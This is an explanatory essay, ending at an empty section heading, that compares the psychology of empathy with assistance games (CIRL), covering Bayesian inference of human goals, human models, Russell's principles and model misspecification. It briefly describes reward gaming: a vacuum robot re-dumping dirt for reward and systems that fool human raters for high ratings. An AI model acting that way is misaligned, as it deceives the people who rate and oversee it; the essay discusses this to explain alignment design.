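# Assistance games as empathic concern fixed by construction

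## Perspective-taking, concern and the rules of an assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players, a person and an AI assistant, who share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant must infer the goal from what the person does and advance it as well as it can. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model under the name CIRL, which much of the literature still uses. They meant it as an answer to what AI researchers call the value alignment problem. A machine pursues whatever objective its designers write down, and people often write down the wrong one. One of their examples is a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

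The model has one part that learns about the person and another that serves the person. Psychologists who study empathy similarly distinguish understanding people from caring about them, and either can occur without the other. A skilled con artist understands the victim very well without caring about them. In a comment on Daniel Batson's essay *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the primatologist Frans de Waal gave the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who he said could put himself in other people's shoes and see what they wanted, and used this to exploit them.

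In the opposite case, an uncle who loved chemistry as a boy spends far too much on a chemistry set that his niece never opens. He cares about her but misjudges what she wants, because he asks himself what he would have wanted at her age.

### Two parts of empathy

Perspective-taking means working out what another person thinks, wants or feels. Empathic concern is a warm feeling for someone in need, also called sympathy or compassion. Davis (1980) introduced the best-known questionnaire that measures them separately, now called the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*. Davis complained that earlier tests combined understanding and feeling into a single score, so nobody could tell which had affected a person's behaviour. He started by giving students more than 50 statements, looked for the ones that clustered together, and ended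 up with 28. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 0 to 4.

The 28 statements form four subscales of seven. The perspective-taking subscale covers attempts to see things from other people's point of view, such as looking at everybody's side of a disagreement before deciding. The empathic concern subscale covers warmth and compassion toward people having a bad time ("I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person"). The personal distress subscale covers the respondent's own anxiety when somebody else is in trouble, such as losing control in an emergency. The fantasy subscale covers getting caught up in the lives of characters in novels and films.

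On the perspective-taking subscale, respondents report how much they try to see things from other people's perspectives. The subscale doesn't test whether their guesses about other people are right, so the uncle could honestly give himself a high score.

Batson, a social psychologist who spent some 35 years testing whether people ever help others for the others' sake, defines empathic concern more exactly as an emotion directed at another person, "elicited by and congruent with the perceived welfare of a person in need". Congruent here means that the feeling is good when things go well for the other person and bad when they go badly. Batson separates feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they feel. His example is an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing but for whom a bystander can still feel a great deal.

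On Batson's account, concern requires the observer to see that the other is in need and to value the other's welfare. It does not require similarity, and Batson and three colleagues tested this in 2005. Undergraduate women read a newspaper piece about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but felt least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). They presumably had a much better idea of what it is like to be a student with a broken leg than to be a dog with one, yet they felt more concern for the dog.

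An AI system may have no emotions, so the part of concern that could carry over to it is the motive. Batson's main hypothesis is that concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare. *Role of external factors in affect sharing and their neural bases*, a review of research on empathy, goes further and defines empathic concern as the motivation to promote the wellbeing of others. Batson describes a study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping gave a person in need a short-term benefit but, for half of the participants, also risked harming that person in the long term. Among participants facing that risk, those whom the experimenters had led to feel concern helped less. They were considering how the person would fare in the end, not just what would please the person now.

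### How far the two come apart in people

Davis gave his final questionnaire to more than 1,100 students at the University of Texas. Scores on perspective-taking and empathic concern correlated at 0.33 among the men and 0.30 among the women, which means the two scales share about a tenth of their variation. Measurement error lowers these correlations somewhat, since each scale has only seven questions. Adjusting for the reliabilities that Davis reports raises them to about 0.45 and 0.41, which still leaves about four fifths of the variation unshared. People who try hard to see other points of view are somewhat more compassionate than average, with many exceptions in both directions.

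Questionnaires record what people think of themselves. Another kind of evidence comes from testing groups in whom either perspective-taking or concern seems to be weak. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) compared four groups, 96 boys in all, aged 9 to 16: boys with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems together with callousness), autistic boys, boys with conduct problems alone, and a comparison group. To measure concern, they described acts of aggression against another boy and asked how much the participant would mind making the victim feel bad. To measure perspective-taking, they told a story about a boy who hides some chocolate while a girl secretly watches him, and asked where each character believed it was. They also showed animations of two triangles that seem to trick one another, and asked what was going on.

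The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did when the aggression was a means of getting something, but they all got full marks on the chocolate story. The autistic boys had ordinary concern for the victim but scored lower on both tests of understanding.

The full marks don't rule out a modest weakness, because the test was too easy to reveal one. The comparison boys averaged 13.93 out of 14. On the triangles, the boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 12.26 for describing intentions, which is closer to the autistic boys' 11.19 than to the comparison boys' 13.75. The shortfall was not statistically significant, but with only 21 boys in the group, that is weak evidence that their understanding is intact.

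Research on adults supports a less sharp version of the con artist's half of the split. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022) reports almost no correlation (0.09) between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their skill at reading mental states from pictures of eyes. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy, which means sharing what others feel and overlaps with Batson's concern without being the same. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two further meta-analyses in which psychopathic people had significant deficits in both understanding others and sharing their feelings, with slightly larger deficits in sharing. Some people do seem to read others tolerably well and care unusually little, though the charming manipulator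 who reads everyone perfectly is an idealisation.

The evidence for autism as the clinical picture of caring without understanding is shakier, and it would be rash to rest much on it. Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, studied 110 members of the general public and linked autistic traits to trouble with perspective-taking, and psychopathic traits to trouble resonating with other people's emotions. But Shirayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Associations among autistic traits, cognitive and affective empathy, and personality traits*, found that 28 autistic adults scored below a control group on both the perspective-taking and empathic concern scales of Davis's own questionnaire. *Individuals with high levels of autistic traits* (2024) reports lower perspective-taking with unchanged concern, but the difference in perspective-taking disappeared once the analysis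 controlled for scores on either of two other questionnaires. Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy and Autism*, warn that measurement problems may have shaped many of these results, and call it a common mischaracterisation that autistic people lack empathy. The example of the uncle doesn't depend on autism, because anyone can misjudge a present.

Experiments can also push ordinary people toward one or the other. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, had 152 business students negotiate in pairs over the sale of a service station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. They could still reach a deal by discovering that the seller would need a job after a sailing trip and that the buyer needed managers. The experimenters told some buyers to work out what the seller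 was thinking and what the seller's interests were, others to concentrate on what the seller was feeling, and a control group to concentrate on their own role.

Pairs reached a deal 76 per cent of the time when the buyer thought about the seller's interests, 54 per cent when the buyer thought about the seller's feelings, and 39 per cent in the control group. However, sellers were most satisfied with how they were treated when the buyer had thought about their feelings (6.3 on a seven-point scale, against 5.7 and 5.0 in the other groups). These results loosely fit the idea that understanding other people is useful whether or not one cares about them. But the difference between 76 and 54 per cent was not statistically significant, and both sets of instructions told buyers to take the seller's perspective, so the experiment compares two styles of perspective-taking as much as it compares understanding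 with concern.

### When imagining leads to caring

Perspective-taking and concern are separable, but in most people perspective-taking increases concern. The standard evidence comes from a method that Batson did much to popularize in the 1980s. In the version that Batson, Early and Salvarani used in 1997, participants listened to a broadcast interview with someone to whom something bad had happened. Some were told to imagine how that person felt, some to imagine how they themselves would feel in the same situation, and others to stay objective and detached. Participants in such experiments then rate how sympathetic, tender or compassionate they feel. Both groups told to imagine feelings reported more concern than the detached listeners.

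Comparing people told to imagine another's feelings with people told to stay objective doesn't show whether imagining raises concern or detachment lowers it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues, 2020) collected 177 such comparisons from 85 papers, including some with a group that had no special instructions. People who imagined the other's feelings reported 0.68 standard deviations more concern than people who stayed objective, but only 0.08 more than people given no special instructions, a difference that was not significant. People given no special instructions reported 0.45 standard deviations more concern than the objective group.

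The instruction to imagine adds little to what listeners already do. People who hear about one person's misfortune seem to start imagining it without prompting, and their reported concern seems to drop when an experimenter tells them to stop. The size of the effect is uncertain. McAuliffe and colleagues' estimates of the difference in reported concern between imagining and staying objective ranged from 0.05 to 0.68, depending on how they corrected for unpublished null results. They judged a medium-sized effect most likely.

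Batson does not think that perspective-taking automatically leads to concern. He points out that a chess player or a negotiator imagines the opponent's position in order to defeat the opponent. He also calls imagining *oneself* in the other's place a slippery stepping-stone to concern, since people can become so absorbed in their own reactions that they lose sight of the other person's need. People who understand someone else usually come to care to some extent, but understanding alone does not guarantee it.

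### The rules of the game

The designer of an AI assistant can build concern for the user into its objective from the start, rather than wait for caring to grow out of understanding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, do this by adapting inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better. A robot that uses this method to watch a person in the morning will infer a strong desire for coffee. If it adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will want coffee itself, which doesn't help the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the robot a permanent objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, so it fetches coffee for the person and gets better at helping as it learns what the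 reward is. In Batson's terms, this brings the robot closer to feeling for the person, rather than feeling as the person feels.

The formal game has these ingredients, with the superscript H for the human and R for the robot, or assistant:

- a set of states of the world, each written s;
- a set of actions open to the human, aᴴ, and another open to the assistant, aᴿ;
- a transition rule, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state s′;
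- a set of possible values of θ, the reward parameter, which is the hidden quantity that says what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number;
- a prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ before anything has happened;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

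Play starts with a random draw from the prior, which sets the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ, although both players know the prior. At every step, both see the current state and choose an action. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each sees what the other did. The transition rule then produces a new state, while θ stays the same throughout. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total of discounted reward.

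The word "receive" can mislead here, because the reward counts toward the assistant's score but the assistant never observes it. In the formal definition, the assistant's strategy depends on the states and actions it has observed. If it could also see the reward, it could often work out θ from that and would hardly need to study the person.

The shared payoff distinguishes this model from the economist's picture of an employer and an employee. An employee has their own desires, so the employer has to devise incentives to align their interests. In an assistance game the assistant has no interests of its own, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace misalignment entirely to missing information. This idea grew into the argument that such an assistant's aim is fixed and only its knowledge can fail. The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without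 separate instructions.

### How the assistant reads the person

The assistant begins with the prior and revises it whenever the person acts. The rule for revising is Bayes' rule. If P(θ) is the assistant's belief before it sees the action aᴴ in state s, then its belief afterwards is

P(θ | s, aᴴ) = P(aᴴ | s, θ) × P(θ) ÷ Σ P(aᴴ | s, θ′) × P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′ (an integral replaces it if θ varies continuously). The bottom line only makes the probabilities add up to one. The work happens in the factor P(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that a person who wants θ would do aᴴ in this situation. That factor is the human model. The assistant never observes a want. It observes an action, and the human model is its only means of getting from the action to the want.

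The game's definition specifies what the human knows and what counts as a good result for the human, but it doesn't include a human model, which is an assumption about how the human will behave. In theory, the game doesn't need one if the two players can agree on a pair of strategies before the human learns θ, because the assistant then knows exactly what each action means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program both parties in this way, so in practice a designer has to supply the human model.

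In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely at the start, and that in the human model a person with θ below one third makes two staples, a person with θ above two thirds makes two paperclips, and anyone in between makes one of each.

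Before the human acts, the robot's average estimate of θ is one half. On that estimate, 50 of each item would be worth 50 and 90 of a single kind only 45, so the robot would make 50 of each. If the human then makes two staples, the robot uses Bayes' rule to rule out every value of θ from one third upward. The remaining values are equally likely, so its average estimate falls to one sixth. The expected value of 90 staples is now 75, compared with 50 for 50 of each and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the robot makes 90 staples.

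A sensible person will take this reasoning into account, which complicates the choice of human model. Suppose the robot assumes, as inverse reinforcement learning traditionally does, that people do whatever is best for them at the moment. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the person makes two staples, the robot will infer that θ is anywhere below one half, 0.25 on average, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will infer that θ is exactly one half and will make fifty of each, worth 50. The person does better to give up 0.02 now and gain 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in this way that a person who understands the robot has a reason to depart from the assumption the robot uses to interpret people.

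People also make plain mistakes, and a human model that allows for none cannot cope with the first one. If a coffee drinker never takes tea and a tea drinker never takes coffee, then someone who takes coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday fits no value of θ at all, and Bayes' rule has nothing left to work with. The usual remedy is the noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational after the physicist whose formula it borrows:

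P(aᴴ | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, aᴴ; θ) is the action's value to a person with reward parameter θ, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ the person could have taken. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Better actions are more likely, and their probability relative to worse ones rises exponentially with the difference in value.

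If a person values their preferred drink one unit more than the other and β is 2, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that they take the preferred drink on any occasion. An assistant that starts out undecided between "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea" will move to 0.88 in favour of coffee after it sees the person take coffee once, and to 0.98 after it sees this a second time. If the person then takes tea, the surprising choice only lowers the assistant's confidence back to 0.88.

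The value of β is an assumption about the person. When β is zero, the person's choices are unrelated to what they want, so the assistant learns nothing from them. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the one that allows no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a range of values in a simulation where a human steers a robot around a grid to show it which areas are valuable, and the robot then moves on its own. The robot lost the least reward from not knowing θ when β was in the middle of the range. A robot that assumed perfect steering did worse because many values of θ share the same perfect route, so the human could not signal which one was true.

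### The two vocabularies side by side

| Psychology of empathy | Assistance game |
|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | The assistant's belief about θ, which it revises by Bayes' rule |
| What an observer takes for granted about how people show their wants | The human model |
| Empathic concern, as a motive to promote someone's welfare | The objective of maximising the person's reward |
| Feeling as the other feels; personal distress | No counterpart |

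This pairing is an interpretation. The technical papers rarely use these terms, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write about value alignment, teaching and reward. But one of their theorems makes the rows easy to separate. It shows that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. That belief contains everything the assistant needs to remember about the person, and it is separate from the objective.

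Concern has the loosest counterpart in an assistance game. Batson's concern is an emotion that arises when someone is in need, whereas the assistant's objective is present from the first step, whether or not anyone is in need. Critics also doubt that maximising a person's reward amounts to concern for the person at all. Another difference is that human concern can depend on perspective-taking. In the listening experiments, people who held back from imagining a stranger's feelings cared less about the stranger. In an assistance game, Bayes' rule changes the assistant's belief about θ but not its objective, so an assistant that has badly misread a person still tries just as hard to maximise that person's reward. These rules exclude the con artist, because the assistant has no payoff of its own to gain by exploiting anyone. They still allow the uncle's mistake with the chemistry set, because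 an assistant with a poor human model may work tirelessly for something it wrongly believes the person wants.

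## The case that the aim is fixed and only knowledge of the person is learned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it easy to make a robot fetch coffee for someone without wanting coffee for itself, since the designer only has to specify that the inferred want belongs to the person. If the robot's aim is defined this way, as maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, then learning about the person can make the robot better at helping but can't change that aim.

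Adopting someone else's reward as one's own is sometimes harmless. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes how Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, taught model helicopters aerobatics by having a program watch expert pilots. Copying the pilots' control movements worked badly, because conditions never repeat exactly. Inferring the path the pilots were trying to fly worked so well that the helicopter outperformed the experts, who react more slowly and make small mistakes. The helicopter could adopt the pilot's goal because it had the same job as the pilot, whereas an assistant has a different job from the person it helps.

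Russell's other example is an official who takes bribes because their salary is too low to pay for their children's university education. A machine that imitated the official would also take bribes, whereas an assistant would infer that the official badly wants the children to be educated and look for ways to achieve this without harming others. Russell compares the assistant to a criminologist, who studies criminals without becoming one. The condition against harming others comes from Russell's wider proposal, in which machines serve everybody's preferences. In the two-player game, only the official's reward counts.

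Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace misalignment entirely to missing information, reasoning that designers who knew the correct reward function could program it in. This assumes that designers can install any objective they can write down. The game's rules guarantee this, but it may not hold for real machines, and Russell concedes that nobody yet has a clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a particular purpose.

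### Russell's three principles

Russell turns the idea into three principles for people who build AI systems:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and then saying which life they would rather have.

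Russell calls a machine that follows the first principle "purely altruistic" because it attaches "absolutely no intrinsic value to its own well-being". It may still look after itself, for example because its owner would dislike paying for repairs. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell contrasts this with the third law of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which tells a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine that exists to help people already has a reason to stay in working order. Batson needed experiments to study people's motives for helping, whereas the designer of Russell's machine sets its motive in advance.

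A person who helps others may also want thanks or approval, and a machine could have a similar fault. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their output, and a system that aims at high ratings can get them by fooling the raters. Russell avoids this by treating praise as evidence about the reward, not as the reward itself. The machine collects "brownie points in heaven", and the person's feedback is at best a tally of them. Tampering with the tally would earn the machine no more points, and it would lose a way of finding out how it was doing. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which describes a trained assistant of this kind, likewise argues that the design removes incentives to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the hidden reward and not on human feedback.

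The third principle concerns perspective-taking, and Russell is optimistic about how much machines could learn about people. They could study the written and filmed record of human life, nearly all of which is about people doing things and other people being upset about it. They could also learn from how people arrange their homes. An alien visiting Earth while everyone was away on holiday could work out from the carpets that people like soft, warm floors, and from the vases in the middle of tables that people don't want them to fall and break.

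In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell says that a machine would form a prior about human preferences by reading novels and watching people, then refine it for each individual. A passer-by who sees someone press buttons on a cash machine and take the money assumes that the person wanted cash. If the person steps back and does it all again, the passer-by is puzzled, then sees a film camera and realises that the person is acting. Russell expects machines to correct their mistakes about people in the same way, as they get more evidence.

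### Why the person teaches

A robot that passively watches someone make coffee will learn how to make it, but a person making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person would do better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and try making a cup even if the first results are undrinkable. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning excludes all of this because it assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the shared payoff gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions and experiment.

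The game with paperclips and staples is simple enough to show this exactly. When the person followed a rule with cut-offs at one third and two thirds, a choice of two staples lowered the robot's average estimate of θ to one sixth. Those cut-offs were arbitrary, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the ones that suit the person best.

Suppose the robot responds to two staples by making 90 staples, to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each. A person who makes two staples ends up with 92 staples, worth 92 × (1 − θ). A person who makes one of each ends up with 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. These values are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. A person with a lower θ should make two staples, and by the same reasoning a person with θ above 51/92, about 0.554, should make two paperclips. Anyone in between should make one of each. The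 robot's responses are also the best it can give to a person who follows this rule, so neither player has a reason to change.

Making one of each now means "I have no strong preference", though nobody programmed that convention. Russell, who retells the example with prices in cents, says that the robot ends up acting just as it would if it knew the person's preferences exactly. This is very nearly true. A robot that knew θ would switch from 90 staples to 50 of each at θ = 4/9, or about 0.444, so the two robots act differently for about 0.25% of the possible values of θ. Where they differ, the person loses at most about 0.11 in value.

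The example also lets us compare how much the learning and the teaching contribute. The figures below are averages over all values of θ and include the person's own two items.

| What the person's choice tells the robot | Average value produced |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the robot ignores it | 51.5 |
| What the person prefers at that moment | 69.0 |
| What the person wants the robot to know | 69.3 |

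Almost all of the gain comes from the robot observing the person. Teaching by the person adds little here, because the person can send only three messages and needs the middle one for only about a tenth of the values of θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a richer task, their grid simulation. The reward on each square depended on how near it was to each of either three or ten landmarks, whose positions both players knew. θ gave each landmark a weight between −1 and 1 for how much the human liked or disliked being near it. The human steered for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random position and had to find its own way to rewarding squares.

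They compared two ways of steering. In an expert demonstration, the human collects as much reward as possible along the way. In an instructive demonstration, the human chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each landmark's influence the path picks up, so φ(τ)·θ is the reward collected on the way. φ_θ is the average measurement the robot would expect from someone with that θ. The squared difference penalises a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the weight of the penalty. On a map with two rewarding areas, the instructive demonstrator visits both, while the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little from the expert beyond where the best place is.

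Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested each kind of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ. After an instructive demonstration, the robot lost less reward from not knowing θ and estimated θ more accurately. The advantage was highly significant on every measure and held for both three and ten landmarks.

The humans in the 500 cases were simulated, and the instructive ones knew how the robot would interpret their actions. The experiment therefore shows that a person who understands the robot gains by teaching it, but not that real people would teach this way. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, again finds that teaching can be much more efficient than having the robot imitate the person, but warns that when people use their actions purely as a code, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them by a different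 rule.

### Learning during the job

Researchers once considered a simpler plan, a form of reward learning, in which a system first learns what people want and then optimises for it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on AI safety research from this period, describes a naive version in which researchers would infer a reward function that represents human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI system to maximise that function.

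This approach runs into trouble when the robot can no longer learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot should act as if the average of its remaining beliefs about θ were the truth, so its uncertainty no longer affects what it does. Russell argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that if a machine can never resolve its uncertainty about the objective, it can average the uncertainty away and pursue a single objective. If more evidence could still arrive, averaging is a mistake, because the machine may do better to wait for the evidence or look for it. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the old and new designs as whether information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it works.

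The paperclip game shows what the extra information is worth. Suppose the person follows the original rule, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds, and makes one of each item. A robot that has finished learning will make 50 of each, worth 50. If it could first ask the person for the exact value of θ, then two times out of three it would find that making 90 of the person's favourite item is worth more than 50. In those cases, the 90 items are worth 55 on average. The chance to ask therefore raises the expected value from 50 to about 53.3, so the robot should ask if the burden of answering is less than 3.3 on the same scale. If the person had made two staples, the question would be worthless, because 90 staples is the best choice for every θ that remains. An assistant that reasons this way asks questions only when the answer could change what it does.

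Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. In principle, it should never do worse if both systems start with the same correct assumptions about the person. An assistant can learn first and act afterwards, or mix the two. But it has many more strategies to choose from, which makes a good one harder to find.

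### Helping stays hard when the aim is given

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, measured how hard it is to find a good strategy when a person and an assistant play the game over many rounds. What the person wants, θ, can differ from round to round. In each round, the person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant also sees its reward, which makes its task easier than in the 2016 game.

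They compare the two players with an ideal pair who use the best fixed strategies that anyone could have picked with hindsight. The number of possible pairs grows explosively. With ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give each player a learning method that runs in a reasonable time and that, over many rounds, earns on average at least 1 − 1/e of what the ideal pair would earn, or about 63 per cent. They measure the shortfall as

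(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the ideal pair) − (total reward of the actual players)

Over T rounds this shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a codebook beforehand, the total grows only about as fast as the square root of T.

Fast methods can always get about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result, but no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. That equation would mean that fast algorithms using random choices could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt. Choosing the assistant's best strategy is roughly like choosing the best short menu for diners with many different tastes, which is also hard. The strategy lists one response for each action the person might take, and the person picks the action whose response suits them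 best that day, much as a diner picks a dish. Each good dish makes the next one less valuable, because some of the diners who would like the new dish are already happy with another.

The 63 per cent guarantee covers the worst case, and many actual games will go better. But it holds only if the person also follows a demanding algorithm, and few people will. Even though the players share a goal completely and the assistant can see the score, they may still fall well short of the best they could do together. A shared goal doesn't give them a shared way to communicate, so an assistant with exactly the right aim can still be a mediocre helper.

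### The separation claim

The position that emerges from this work can be called the separation claim: an assistant in an assistance game can be wrong only in its beliefs about the person, never in its aim. For a single final choice, the assistant picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(θ) × R(a; θ)

where the sum runs over every possible θ and R(a; θ) is the reward that a person with that θ would get from the action. Everything the assistant learns about the person changes P(θ). Nothing it learns changes R or the instruction to maximise. The claim describes an ideal assistant that always finds the best action given its beliefs. A real one can also fail because the calculation is too hard, as the 2026 result shows, but that would be a failure of skill and would leave its aim intact.

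If the claim is right, **the assistant's aim is meaningful even without a human model**. The game's definition doesn't include the human model, so two assistants with different human models can disagree about what a person wants while trying to do the same thing. The uncle who bought the chemistry set and a better-informed aunt would disagree about which present to buy, but both want their niece to enjoy it. Russell does tie preferences to behaviour, and says that a preference that could never affect any choice, even a hypothetical one, would probably be meaningless. A defender of the separation claim can accept this, because the connection between the niece's wants and her choices is a fact about her, whether or not her uncle understands it.

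It also follows that **small errors of understanding do little harm**. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability the assistant gives to any value or group of values of θ is off by at most 0.05. It will misjudge the expected reward of any action by at most 0.05. At worst, it overrates the action it picks by 0.05 and underrates the best one by the same amount, so it loses at most 0.1 in expected reward. Often it loses nothing. In the paperclip game, the robot makes 90 staples whenever its average estimate of θ is below 4/9, so a robot that puts the average at one quarter when it should be one sixth still makes the right choice. This argument covers errors in the assistant's beliefs about θ, but it doesn't limit how far a slightly mistaken human model could push those beliefs from the truth.

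Finally, **errors can be corrected**. Suppose an assistant starts out 95 per cent sure that the coffee drinker, who picks their preferred drink 88 per cent of the time, prefers tea. After seeing the person choose coffee three times in a row, it will be about 95 per cent sure that they prefer coffee. Russell argues that an assistant will eventually reach the truth as long as it initially gives the person's real preferences some probability, however small. Until then, its uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person overrule it or switch it off.

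Russell also explains how this can fail. If a person values paperclips at 12 cents, but the robot is certain from the start that the value lies between 25 and 75 cents, the robot will become more and more convinced that the answer is 25. Russell's remedy is never to rule out any logically possible preference, which is hard to do in practice. Someone might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, and a robot looking for a single number will never discover this. In the coffee example, the assistant also needs a human model with the correct rate at which the person picks the drink they like less, or it will change its mind at the wrong speed. In the basic game that rate is an assumption, and the assistant doesn't revise it as it watches the person make more choices.

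## The case that the human model decides what the assistant is aiming at

The separation claim assumes that "the person's reward" refers to something definite, which the assistant knows well or badly. The opposing argument is that the assistant acts on this phrase by serving whichever want best explains the person's behaviour according to its human model. If the model is wrong, the assistant can pursue a different goal even though its instruction to maximise the person's reward hasn't changed.

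### Seven cakes in ten days

Suppose a person who can have cake or fruit after lunch chooses cake on seven days out of ten. An assistant that does the person's shopping considers two possibilities, "wants cake" and "wants to eat healthily", and treats them as equally likely at first.

One assistant assumes that the person is noisily rational, with β at 1, and values the better option one unit more than the other. Under this model, someone who wants cake takes it with probability 0.731, and someone who wants to eat healthily takes it with probability 0.269. Each choice of cake multiplies the odds that the person wants cake by about 2.7, and each choice of fruit divides them by the same amount. After seven cakes and three pieces of fruit, the odds are about 55 to 1, so the assistant is 98 per cent sure that the person wants cake.

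Another assistant has a human model that allows for temptation, in which a health-minded person gives in and takes cake 70 per cent of the time and a cake lover takes it 95 per cent of the time. A day with cake is weak evidence of what the person wants, because both kinds of people usually take it, but a day with fruit is strong evidence, because the health-minded person is six times as likely to choose fruit (30 per cent against 5). After the same ten days, this assistant assigns a 96 per cent probability to the person wanting to eat healthily.

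Two assistants have the same objective and have seen the same choices, but one fills the kitchen with cake and the other stops buying it.

More of the same evidence makes this error worse, although a defender of the separation claim can call it an error of belief and expect more evidence to correct it. If the person keeps up the pattern for 100 days, each assistant will put the odds above a hundred trillion to one, but in favour of opposite wants. Neither has any reason to suspect its human model, because the want it has settled on would lead to cake on roughly 70 per cent of days, which is what happens. An assistant that gave the two human models equal weight would be almost exactly undecided after ten days, and would at least have a reason to ask. With β at 0.85, however, a cake lover who sometimes slips and a health-minded person who often gives in would both take cake 70 per cent of the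 time, and the assistant could not tell them apart however many lunches it observed.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a similar case. A simulated person goes out to eat three times, choosing a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. On the way to the cafe, the person takes a long detour that avoids the donut shop. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, while a model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as random error. The models disagree less here than in the cake example. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people which place the person preferred, 54 per cent said the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

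*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in a human model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will identify the best course of action if, in every situation, the real person takes the best action more often than any other. The health-minded cake eater doesn't meet this condition. The observer will rank *all* courses of action correctly only if the person follows the noisily rational formula itself, although β can differ from the assumed value. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such margin for error. The paper uses an all-or-nothing standard, so a slightly wrong answer and the opposite of the right answer both count as failures.

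### Any want fits any behaviour

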